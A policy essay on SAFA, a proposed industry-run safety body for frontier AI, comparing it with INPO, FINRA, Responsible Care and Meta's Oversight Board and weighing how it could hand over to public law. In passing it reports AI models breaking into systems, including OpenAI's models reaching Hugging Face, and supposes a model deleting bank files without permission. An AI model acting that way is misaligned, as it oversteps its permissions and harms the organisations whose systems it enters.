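In December 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's main trade association responded in 1988 with Responsible Care, a programme its members had to adopt. Members promised to follow codes of practice on subjects such as preventing pollution and planning for emergencies, and they reported on their own progress. The association did not require outside certification until the 2000s.

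Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme's results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used federal records of toxic releases from 1987 to 1996, weighted by each chemical's toxicity, and compared plants with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies in the programme started out dirtier than average and improved more slowly than companies outside it. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, and noted that the association had not expelled any member for breaking the codes.

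The companies that joined may have differed from the rest in ways the data did not capture. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, deals with this more carefully by adjusting for the fact that companies chose whether to join. It covers more than 3,000 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimates that taking part in the programme made a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution 15.9 percent higher, on average, than it would otherwise have been. Plants in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4 percent a year, so the increase was equivalent to roughly four years of reductions.

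Plants estimate their own releases for these records, so a programme that encourages careful counting could make members look dirtier than they are. In a companion study, the same two economists estimated that Responsible Care reduced accidents by more than two thirds. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and makes the news, while a slow leak into a river mostly harms people downstream. If that explains the different results, an AI body may be good at preventing embarrassing break-ins but bad at controlling harms that nobody can trace to a particular model.

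### Stockbrokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. It took its present form in 2007, but its predecessor registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 1939. By law, most firms that sell securities to the public must belong to it. FINRA writes rules for them, inspects their records, and can fine, suspend or expel them.

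The SEC supervises all of this work. FINRA must submit proposed rules to the SEC, which publishes them for comment and decides whether to approve them. A firm that loses a disciplinary case can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. FINRA's board also has more public governors than industry governors. The Council on Foreign Relations article on designing an AI regulator warns that this safeguard can weaken through "composition drift", as the public members acquire conflicts of interest.

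FINRA imposes real penalties, though not always large ones. In 2021 it ordered the trading company Robinhood to pay about $70 million, its largest penalty to that point but less than 4 percent of Robinhood's revenue for the year. Expulsion is far more serious, because an expelled firm can no longer do business with the public. For that reason, a federal appeals court held in 2024 that FINRA probably cannot expel a member before the SEC can review the decision.

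FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary histories, so outsiders can check how well the system works. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used these records in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019) and found that about 7 percent of advisers had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44 percent of those who lost their jobs were working in the industry again within a year. Past offenders were about five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again. These figures show that FINRA leaves many bad brokers in business, but not how many there would be without it.

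A government regulator that oversees an industry body can miss the same misconduct the body misses. Bernard Madoff's brokerage belonged to FINRA and its predecessor for decades, and he had served on the predecessor's board. Neither FINRA nor the SEC caught his fraud before he confessed in 2008. FINRA said it had no authority over the advisory business through which he stole the money. A developer could likewise keep its riskiest model outside an AI body's jurisdiction, for instance by using it only inside the company.

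### Meta's Oversight Board

Since 2020 Meta has let an outside board review its decisions about what people may post. Meta chose four co-chairs, who helped it choose the other members. The members include law professors, journalists and a former prime minister of Denmark. In 2022 Meta added $150 million to the trust that pays for the board. Meta cannot dismiss a member for an unwelcome ruling.

When Meta's Oversight Board decides that a post should stay up or come down, Meta has to comply unless that would break the law. The Board can also make recommendations, such as changes to Meta's rules, but Meta only has to respond to them. In 2023 the Board ruled that Meta should remove a video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his opponents with violence. It also recommended suspending his accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video but did not suspend his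 accounts.

The Board handles very few cases. In 2022 users submitted about 1.3 million appeals, and it published 12 decisions. It has probably done more through its recommendations. By late 2025 it had made more than 300, and by the Board's count Meta had carried out or begun work on about three quarters of them. The Board counts a clearer notice to users the same as a change in what they may say.

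Meta's Oversight Board has sometimes refused to shield the company from responsibility for its decisions. When Meta asked it to rule on Donald Trump's suspension in 2021, the Board upheld the suspension but said that Meta's rules did not allow an indefinite penalty, and told the company to choose a proper one. Later that year it complained that Meta had not been fully open about a programme that gave prominent users special treatment. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that the programme covered 5.8 million accounts. However independent the Board's members were, they had relied on Meta for what they knew about it.

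Meta can also change its rules without the Board's approval. In January 2025 it announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The Board complained that April that Meta had made the changes hastily and had published nothing about any prior assessment of their effect on human rights, but it had no power to reverse them. An AI body with similar powers might be able to rule on whether a developer broke its safety policy, but not to stop the developer from rewriting the policy first.

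### What separates the cases that worked

INPO and FINRA have the better records. Both inspect their members, can make a bad result expensive, and work alongside a regulator that can stop a member from operating. Companies in either industry can hardly avoid joining. Responsible Care had none of these features in the years researchers studied. The Oversight Board's rulings bind Meta only on individual posts.

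Board independence explains less of a standards body's success than one might expect. Utility executives run INPO, which did well. The Oversight Board consists entirely of outsiders, but it cannot stop Meta's most important decisions. A private standard seems to need some connection to public power, such as the SEC's approval of FINRA's rules. The existence of a regulator is not enough, since the Environmental Protection Agency enforced pollution laws throughout the period the Responsible Care studies covered but did not supervise Responsible Care or punish companies for breaking its codes.

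Four cases cannot establish this as a general rule. If each of the six design choices had only two options, there would be 64 possible combinations, and these bodies cover at most four. The successful cases also share several features, so they don't show whether compulsory membership, inspection or the regulator mattered most. Success means something different in each case: fewer reactor shutdowns, less pollution, fewer dishonest brokers, fairer decisions about posts. The cases are also famous, and someone who picked other examples might reach another conclusion.

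A larger study, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), gives the pattern some support. It examined American industrial sites that had promised the government to police their own compliance with environmental law. Sites with a poor record were less likely to keep the promise. Sites were more likely to keep it if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, but less likely if regulators had explicitly threatened them with punishment beforehand, perhaps because those companies promised only to escape the threat. The best time to found an AI body may therefore be while regulators are paying attention but before they have threatened any particular company.

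### Hassabis's proposal

SAFA began with *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published on 14 July 2026. The essay called for a "Standards Body" modelled on FINRA and overseen by the federal government. Industry would probably provide most of the money, because the body would need to hire excellent researchers and buy a lot of computing power. Hassabis told Axios in an interview (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026) that most of the board should be independent members, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community.

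The process would work as follows.

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and a threshold on each. A model that passes the thresholds counts as "frontier", whatever country it comes from and whether or not anyone can download it. Other models are exempt.
2. The developer submits the model up to 30 days before release. At first it does so voluntarily.
3. The body and federal agencies test the model for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception.
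4. The body updates its tests, perhaps every three months. It begins by consulting developers about them, but later writes secret tests of its own so that nobody can train a model to pass.
5. Once the process has proved reliable, a model must pass before its developer may release it in the United States.

Hassabis would also let the body coordinate a slowdown if the dangers became serious enough.

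The fifth step matters most, but the essay leaves open who decides when the process is reliable enough to become compulsory. If the developers decide, the voluntary stage could last for years. A law could prevent this by making the tests compulsory on a fixed date unless the regulator found a serious fault in them.

Developers could also evade the benchmark threshold. Suppose a model counts as frontier if it scores at least 80 on a hacking test. A developer whose model scores 81 could train it to do slightly worse on that test, release it without review, and restore the ability in an update a month later. Hassabis suggests that developers will want the frontier label because it carries prestige. Some probably will, but a company in a hurry may care more about saving the 30 days. The body would therefore need the power to retest a model after an update.

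Dario Amodei has called for an agency more like the Federal Aviation Administration, which could itself block an unsafe model. His company, Anthropic, still joined the plan for an industry body.

### What is known about SAFA

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Google and Anthropic on Hassabis's idea, according to eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported the proposed name and a plan to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. By then the companies had dropped federal oversight, which gives FINRA most of its force. They had wanted it, but the White House's draft order for it had stalled, so they decided to go ahead without the government.

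The fullest public account of the plan is a Chinese-language article by 李佳 (Li Jia), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which summarises The Information's reporting. SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, certify auditors, and specify how developers should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made. Specifying this could be useful, since vague promises are hard for an auditor to check.

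The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members thought that CAISI, the government's testing body, lacked the resources to do enough, and wanted SAFA to add its own tests. Li reports that the division of work between the two bodies was unsettled. Both may test for hacking but leave something else untested because each assumes the other has covered it.

A central tester would also hold secrets belonging to every developer. According to the Council on Foreign Relations paper, it would probably become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, a problem FINRA never had to the same degree. SAFA could reduce the danger by testing models on the developers' own secure computers, but it would then depend on each developer for access.

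**Incident reports** could bring the quickest benefit, as they did in nuclear power after 1979. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a conference in September that accidents with a new technology are unavoidable and that the industry should report them openly. The Open Secure AI Alliance, whose more than 120 members include Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, had already proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange in August. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that participating companies would have to disclose certain mishaps involving AI agents and keep detailed records of them. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that the reports would go through a confidential channel, and that the alliance would warn affected parties and look for recurring failures.

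Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had not joined the alliance when it published the proposal. If they report only to SAFA while the companies that use their models report only to the alliance, both bodies could miss a pattern. Suppose a model deletes files without permission at three banks and once in a developer's own tests. The alliance would know about three incidents and SAFA about one. The two bodies should at least share a reporting format and exchange their findings.

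**Certifying auditors.** SAFA will probably start too late to certify the first auditors. The signatories of the Joint Commitment have to hire theirs this month, and Stan's account of the deadlines mentions no body that has to approve the auditors. By the time SAFA begins deciding who is qualified, they will already have contracts, and SAFA will be under pressure to approve the ones its founders use.

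Li's list of candidates for SAFA's senior posts includes Sriram Krishnan, who advised Trump on AI, Arati Prabhakar, who directed Biden's science office, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. The possible scientific advisers include Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, and Beth Barnes, who runs METR. The working group had not yet approached some of the people on the list. If SAFA certified auditors, Barnes would have a conflict of interest, because she would be advising the body that decides whether METR qualifies. Her ability makes her an obvious choice, but she would have to leave METR or stay out of those decisions.

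**Membership.** The first round of evaluations was not expected to include Meta and many developers of open models, which would leave out some powerful models. SAFA's standards could cover these developers later if their models passed its thresholds.

As of early December, the three companies do not appear to have announced a chief executive, a charter or a firm date. They also have not explained what SAFA would publish, who would appoint its board, or what it would do to a member that failed a test. Stan reported in September that SAFA's enforcement powers had not been set out. The table compares what is known about SAFA with the four older bodies.

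| Choice | INPO | Responsible Care, 1988–2001 | FINRA | Oversight Board | SAFA, as reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Board | Utility executives | Chemical executives | More public than industry governors | Outsiders; Meta helped choose the first members | Undecided; Hassabis wanted an independent majority |
| Members | All US nuclear operators | Companies in the trade association | Most brokerage firms, by law | Meta only | Undecided; three founders |
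| Standards | Written by INPO with industry experts | Written by the association | Written by FINRA, approved by the SEC | Written by Meta; the Board interprets them and advises | To be written by SAFA |
| Publication | Plant reports stay secret | Little about single companies | Disciplinary histories | Decisions and recommendations | Unknown |
| Penalties | Embarrassment, higher insurance costs | No expulsions by 2000 | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Meta must obey rulings on single posts | Unknown |
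| Public backstop | The NRC can close a plant | General pollution law only | The SEC | None in the United States | None planned |
| Results | Far fewer emergency shutdowns, partly thanks to the NRC | More pollution, fewer accidents | Many penalties, but many repeat offenders | Many small changes; no control over major ones | Not yet launched |

SAFA is nominally modeled on FINRA, but its planned powers are closer to those of Responsible Care. It might still work better than Responsible Care, because outside testers could check what its members report.

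### The case for SAFA

Supporters can argue that an industry body could be founded quickly and have a procedure ready before the next emergency. In June 2026 the government froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure to follow. Hassabis told Axios that this was "a bit of a wake-up call". But a procedure that developers agree among themselves would not bind the officials who issued the order, and a body founded quickly may still take years to become effective. INPO opened nine months after Three Mile Island, and Peach Bottom's owner was still ignoring it eight years after the accident.

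They also argue that the industry has the expertise. The law professor Kevin Frazier writes that existing government systems are ill-suited to detecting the risks of advanced models or judging developers' safeguards, in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). The Lawfare essay *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* adds that industry money would let a self-regulator pay market wages, which salary rules prevent government agencies from doing. This is probably SAFA's greatest advantage. It also means that the people who write the tests may come from the companies being tested, at least until SAFA can write tests that no developer has seen. SAFA could hire more widely from the start, since a hospital's security chief knows things about an attack on a hospital that an AI researcher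 does not.

Perhaps the best argument for SAFA is that no public alternative exists. The White House reportedly told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further, so they are doing roughly what the administration asked. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, accepts in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader ...* (2026) that self-regulators can play a narrow role in AI, but argues from the history of finance that they cannot replace public oversight. The two positions are compatible if SAFA sticks to jobs that a regulator could later take over, such as designing tests and collecting incident reports.

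### The case against it

Critics' most obvious complaint is that the companies would be judging themselves. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI. The Lawfare essay replies that developers already have enormous influence over AI policy through private lobbying, and that a self-regulator would replace this with a formal public process that includes the government and outsiders. That is a fair defence of a body like FINRA, which has to publish its proposed rules and get the SEC's approval. It is a weak defence of SAFA, because the government has no part in it and nobody has promised a public process. The companies could also continue to lobby in private.

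SAFA could partly answer the complaint by letting its independent directors choose their own successors, hire the chief executive and approve the budget, and by adopting standards without needing the founders' consent. Foreign governments might still not recognize its authority. Writers for the Council on Foreign Relations doubt that Brussels, London, Seoul or Tokyo would accept an American body with industry funding as the judge of international standards. On 22 September, two days before the news of SAFA's name, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI.

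Smaller companies fear that the founders will write rules to keep them out. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He said he wanted guardrails too, and that the dispute was over "who writes them". Hassabis can reply that his plan exempts every model below the frontier, so a start-up would face no test until it had built a model as powerful as the largest companies' models. But the body would set the threshold, and if it lowered it from 80 to 60 on some benchmark, dozens of small companies might need to pay for evaluations that Google could easily afford. Smaller developers and makers of open models should therefore have seats on the committee that sets the threshold, which would also reduce the antitrust risk.

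The lack of a penalty is the hardest criticism to answer. Senator Bernie Sanders told a safety event in Washington that technology leaders could not be trusted to keep voluntary promises, and called for binding international rules. SAFA's members could agree to penalties by contract, but a member can resign instead of paying, so a penalty deters it only as much as losing membership would. If membership is worth $200 million in all to a developer, and releasing a model that failed its tests would earn it $300 million, the developer does better to release the model and leave.

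SAFA could change this by asking each member for a deposit. Suppose every developer places $150 million with an independent trustee when it joins, and loses the money if it releases a model that failed or if it resigns to avoid a penalty. The developer in the example would then lose $350 million to gain $300 million, so it would do better to fix the model. (These figures are invented.) The founders could agree to this before the launch, without a law. The deposit would deter some companies, though, probably the least careful ones. They could still release their models immediately, because SAFA couldn't bar them from the business for refusing its terms, as FINRA can with brokers.

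## Keeping private oversight from delaying public law

Weak penalties would matter less if a public regulator replaced SAFA within a year or two. But a private body can make that regulator less likely by weakening demand for public regulation, an effect called displacement. Suppose a model damages a hospital's computers and a senator plans to propose compulsory testing. If she hears that SAFA already tests models, she may drop the proposal, even if SAFA's tests are poor.

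A private body can also delay or weaken a law that everyone still wants. If it hires most of the people who know how to test frontier models, a new public agency will struggle to find staff. If legislators copy its tests into law because no others exist, the companies will have written the rules they must obey.

How much harm private oversight does by delaying public law depends on how likely a good law was to pass without it. Bills on frontier AI had stalled in Congress well before anyone proposed SAFA, so there may be little federal legislation for it to displace. But California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that Congress could override, and a private scheme that looks adequate makes overriding them easier to defend.

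### How much self-restraint stops a law

Getting a law passed takes money and effort. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) describes companies that take advantage of this by restraining themselves just enough to make a political campaign not worthwhile.

| What the public does | Value of the protection | Cost of campaigning | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Campaigns for a strict law | 70 | 40 | 30 |
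| Accepts a voluntary scheme that works as promised | 35 | 0 | 35 |
| Accepts a voluntary scheme that works badly | 10 | 0 | 10 |

If the companies do nothing, the public campaigns for the law and gains a net 30. If they offer a scheme worth 35, the law would add only another 35, which is less than the 40 it costs to win, so the public doesn't campaign. It is 5 better off than if it had. The companies are better off too, provided the scheme costs them less than the law would.

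Thomas Lyon, one of the three economists, defends this kind of bargain in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003), an article for the magazine *Regulation*. He argues that politics is expensive for everyone and often produces inflexible rules. If the voluntary effort falls short, activists can still campaign with the resources they saved.

People will campaign only if they find out that the scheme delivers too little. Suppose a campaign would gain them 30, and they believe the scheme is worth 35 when it really delivers 10. They stay quiet and end up 20 worse off than if they had campaigned. Even if they are unsure whether the scheme is worth 35 or 10, they will stay quiet whenever they are more than 80 percent confident in the higher figure, because the scheme's expected value is then above 30. If an evaluator published evidence that lowered their confidence from 90 to 70 percent, they would campaign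 again.

Companies gain by exaggerating what an oversight scheme does, and a body that keeps its results secret is more likely to delay a law than one that publishes its members' failures. A developer that wants to show it isn't trying to prevent a law should therefore let outsiders measure its scheme and publish what they find.

How much companies must offer also depends on the cost of campaigning. If a bad accident cut that cost from 40 to 20, a campaign would leave the public 50 better off, and companies would have to offer more than that to prevent one. If a deadlocked Congress raised the cost to 65, any scheme worth more than 5 would be enough. Maxwell and colleagues found some support for this in records of toxic chemical releases, which companies cut when the threat of regulation grew. They measured that threat by the membership of conservation groups. Anyone who wants strict voluntary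 rules for AI should therefore hope that the threat of a law remains serious.

The model assumes the public is one group that can campaign if it wants to, but many of the people frontier AI puts at risk live outside the United States. It also leaves out how quickly AI changes. A scheme worth 35 today might be worth 15 after two more generations of AI models, and the campaigners may have disbanded by then. In a later model, from *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays.

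### Whether people really lose interest

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments on voters, government officials, and activists reached with help from the conservation group Audubon. They found that even fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes by companies made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. This included the activists and officials, who know more than ordinary voters about how such programmes can fail.

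The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. If Meta and the makers of open models all joined an AI body such as SAFA, it could test dangerous models that would otherwise go untested, but the case for a law would look weaker because the gap in testing would no longer be obvious.

This evidence comes from environmental programmes, not AI audits, and an experiment measures what people want shortly after they learn about a programme. Over several years, opponents would have time to point out its faults, and a few more break-ins by AI models could undo any reassurance it gave. In two other experiments, on practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs, company announcements sometimes increased support for legislation, apparently by drawing attention to a problem. The effect varied with people's politics. The evidence doesn't show that every private scheme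 delays a law, but founders have good reason to check whether theirs does.

### When one company goes first

DuPont helped bring about stricter rules by acting before it had to. It was the world's leading producer of CFCs, the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that damage the ozone layer. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve production by 1999. After new evidence of the damage appeared in March 1988, DuPont volunteered to stop making CFCs altogether by 1999. By June 1990 governments had amended the protocol to end production by 2000, a change many people credited to DuPont's decision.

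Lyon explains that DuPont had shown regulators that giving up CFCs was affordable, so governments could reasonably require other companies to do the same. DuPont also gained more than anyone from the stricter rule because it had a large lead in making substitutes. Lyon contrasts this with Responsible Care, which chemical companies adopted together, partly to forestall government intervention. In his view, companies that act as an industry are usually protecting themselves from regulation, while a company that acts alone is often looking for an advantage over its rivals.

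A developer that wants a law may therefore do more to help it pass by accepting outside oversight first than by waiting for an industry body. Anthropic gave METR's staff employee-like access, which makes it harder for another developer to claim that such access is impossible. Anthropic could help further by publishing what the arrangement cost, how long it delayed any release, and whether anything leaked. Legislators should still check whether a developer shares DuPont's motive, since it may recommend a rule that it already meets and its competitors can't.

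AI law already draws on private practice. In 2023, Anthropic published its first policy for managing dangerous capabilities, and other developers later published their own. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish such a framework, and the European Union's code of practice also calls for one. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, observes that a federal transparency rule would be quick to set up because Congress could start from the developers' own documents and the formats in SB 53 and the European code.

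This supports the view that private work can prepare the way for law, but it also shows a risk that legislators will only copy what developers already do. California and New York require disclosure, which the leading developers already practised to some extent. They do not require any level of safety, and the developers had not set one for themselves. Legislators can go beyond common practice, as Illinois did with its yearly audits.

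### Whether private regulators weaken the state

In *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, published in The Dispatch, the policy researcher Anton Leicht opposes relying on private bodies. He discusses SB 813, a 2025 California bill that offered developers protection from lawsuits if they followed the standards of a licensed private organisation. The appropriations committee held the bill back that year.

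Like Cordelli, Leicht fears that governments would lose knowledge they need, because officials would have less reason to follow the technology closely or stay in touch with experts. Private governance would also discourage legislators from fixing liability law, because developers join to escape lawsuits and would lose that reason if lawsuits stopped being unpredictable and frightening. Only a government can step in before a reckless release. Leicht would accept private governance if the state expanded its own abilities at the same time.

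The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who proposed regulatory markets with Jack Clark, argues instead in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) that governments never had most of this knowledge. Earlier technologies were based on public science and published patents, and a regulator could buy a car and crash-test it. Frontier models cost too much for universities to reproduce, and the people who understand them best have promised to keep their employers' secrets. On this view, private evaluators that report to the government would add to its knowledge.

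Both can be right about different bodies. A private body would reduce what the government knows if it hired away CAISI's testers, and add to it if it sent CAISI its results every month. SAFA's founders could choose to share results this way without waiting for a law.

### What the companies have lobbied for

The companies' lobbying is better evidence of their intentions than their general statements about regulation. In a March 2025 proposal to the White House, OpenAI explicitly offered developers' voluntary cooperation with the federal government in exchange for relief from state AI laws. Congress then considered a moratorium on state AI laws. Amodei opposed it in the *New York Times*, and the Senate rejected it 99 to 1.

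In August 2025 a political fund called Leading the Future started with more than $100 million. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in a personal capacity. The fund later campaigned against Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

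OpenAI's position has since moved towards binding rules. Its June 2026 blueprint called for compulsory testing, a month before its models broke into Hugging Face. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a senior OpenAI executive endorsed the FRONTIER Act. But the blueprint would also have Congress override state laws on the same risks. OpenAI may sincerely want one national rule instead of fifty different ones, or it may want a weak national rule in place of a strict Californian one. Legislators could find out which by asking whether it would still support a federal law that let states set stricter rules.

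A government-sponsored voluntary pledge can make companies fight harder against a law. Lyon describes how President Clinton proposed an energy tax in 1993, abandoned it within months, and turned to voluntary programmes that offered companies subsidies and good publicity. If companies expect a pleasant alternative when a bill fails, they have more to gain by defeating it. The Joint Commitment could have this effect if developers come to expect another voluntary pledge at the White House after each failed bill.

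### Terms for handing over

The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* records that the companies that made promises to President Biden's administration in 2023 intended to keep them "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". This clause sensibly avoids a gap between the promise and the law, but nobody has the job of deciding when a law covers "substantially the same issues". For example, the companies promised to have outsiders try to make their models misbehave before major releases. A developer might claim that SB 53 had replaced that promise, although the law requires no outside testing. The clause also gives companies no reason to want a law, since without one they can continue under an undemanding promise for decades.

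An expiry date would put some pressure on SAFA's founders to support a public law, but they have to choose carefully what expires. If SAFA closed on 1 January 2029 and Congress had still not passed a law, no one would do its work. It would be better for SAFA to keep testing and collecting incident reports while its founders lost the right to advertise its certificate. Suppose the certificate brings a developer $30 million a year in extra profit. Complying with a public law would cost the developer $10 million a year but let it advertise a public certificate worth just as much. If the right to advertise SAFA's certificate never expires, the developer is $10 million a year better off without the law. If the right does expire, the developer gains nothing without the law and $20 million a year with it.

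Legislators can also reward developers for getting outside audits before the law requires them. Lyon writes that the second Bush administration promised companies that cut greenhouse gases early that they would get credit if limits ever became compulsory. The credits were worthless without a law, so companies that expected to receive them had a reason to support one. An AI law could similarly count an earlier outside audit towards a developer's first compulsory one. Lyon warns that companies will claim credit for things they would have done anyway, so the law should count only audits that met its rules on independence and publication.

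Companies that say they support legislation should name a specific bill, because a company can easily favour "sensible regulation" while opposing every draft. Each of SAFA's founders could publish the number of the bill it supports, the changes it wants, and its payments to trade associations or political funds that oppose the bill. If the bill died, the founder would have six months to name another.

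The public agency will also need to understand and change the tests it inherits. Khan points out that whoever defines a benchmark defines what counts as dangerous, so a neutral law based on the industry's benchmarks is in effect the industry's own system. A private body should therefore hand over the results behind each threshold, the options it rejected and any objections from its staff. It can publish most of this straight away and give the tests that must stay secret to a government institute.

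Before SAFA opens, it should plan how its records and staff could move to a public regulator. Developers will probably share records with SAFA under contracts that forbid it to pass them on, and a member that dislikes a new regulator could use such a contract to withhold evidence from it. Every contract should therefore allow the transfer in advance. SAFA could also send copies to CAISI regularly, so that the records would survive a quarrel among the founders. SAFA's employees should be free to join the public agency immediately, and SAFA could lend it some of them for a year. But a tester on loan who plans to return to SAFA has a reason to be lenient with its members, so the agency should keep these testers away from decisions about companies that fund SAFA.

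### What could take over

The Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act (FRONTIER Act) is the most concrete candidate. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five co-sponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would require developers to publish information about their models, write risk management plans, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents, with stricter rules for larger developers.

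The bill would also license "independent verification organisations" to judge whether a developer's safety plan keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds, not only whether the developer follows it. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, praise the bill for placing the verifiers outside the developers rather than in an industry-run body. They hope it will create a profession of AI verifiers, and that insurers will use the results to price risks they can't judge today. Andrew Freedman is not a neutral judge of this model, because he runs Fathom, which promotes it and sponsored SB 813.

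The bill grew out of a larger draft, the Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have suspended state AI laws for three years. One safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor. Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act by early December. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, and this one ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

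OpenAI's blueprint would give the government the main role in oversight. Once CAISI had enough staff, the most capable models would have to go through its tests before release. Private auditors would also check large developers every year. But CAISI could only recommend changes. A developer could release a model against CAISI's advice as long as it published the findings and its own response. It could also release a model if CAISI missed its deadline.

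Khan objects that automatic permission makes the test weakest when CAISI is busiest. If CAISI can test two models a month and developers submit five, three could go on sale untested, perhaps including the most dangerous. She suggests a limited extension instead. Anthropic's framework, published eight days after OpenAI's, would let the government reverse a release as well as block one.

She also asks why the blueprint relies on private auditors at all. Governments license private inspectors when they have too many inspections to do themselves, but there are only about five frontier developers. Public testers might start sooner and would not depend on fees from the companies they judge.

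**Regulatory markets** would rely on private organisations the most. In Hadfield's plan, the government sets a required outcome, for instance that a model must not make it easier for a terrorist to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. It then licenses several private regulators, which each work out their own tests and requirements. Every developer must hire one and stay in good standing with it. Unlike FINRA, these regulators would compete with each other. Hadfield wants this so that investors will pay for better methods, and so that the government can suspend one regulator without leaving the industry unregulated.

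Developers may choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield answers that any regulator that fails to achieve the outcomes the government sets would lose its licence and all its customers. This deters leniency only if the government detects failures often enough. Suppose a regulator earns $20 million a year from two developers who pay equally, and a strict finding has a 40 percent chance of driving one of them away. Strictness would cost it an average of $4 million a year. If the regulator would lose all $20 million when caught wrongly passing a model, the government must catch more than a fifth of such cases for strictness to pay.

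Those cases would be hardest to catch where the dangers are worst. A government can compare regulators by counting car crashes, but it can't wait for biological attacks to happen before judging them. It would have to assess whether each regulator's methods were sound, which takes much of the expertise that the plan is meant to let it do without. Hadfield accepts that governments would need technical staff, though perhaps fewer or of a different kind.

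| Successor | Who checks developers | What SAFA could hand over | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed independent organisations | Audit methods, incident records and a list of auditors who have done the work | House bill, not passed |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI before release, private auditors every year | Tests, results and staff for CAISI | A company's proposal; Congress has not adopted it |
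| Regulatory markets | Competing private regulators that the government licenses | Its methods, to all the competitors; it would need to cut its ties to developers to apply for a licence itself | An academic proposal; the FRONTIER Act uses part of the idea |

All three need reliable tests and qualified people, which will take years to develop, but Congress can cancel state laws in a day. Khan warns that if Congress cancels them first, there may be a period with no working law. If Congress suspended state laws for three years and CAISI took two years to get ready, Americans would have the new system for only one of those years. A federal law could avoid this gap by leaving SB 53 and the other state laws in force until the public tests begin.

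Congress could also start with a simpler measure, a registry of advanced models. In 2023, Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed that developers register their most advanced models with the government and disclose in confidence how they trained them, what tests they ran and what dangers they know of. Businesses would face penalties for buying an unregistered model, so the government could quickly halt most sales of a model by suspending its registration. The registry could open before there is an agreed test for danger, and its staff would learn what developers know while preparing for harder work. SAFA's members could prepare the same disclosures now and send them to CAISI.
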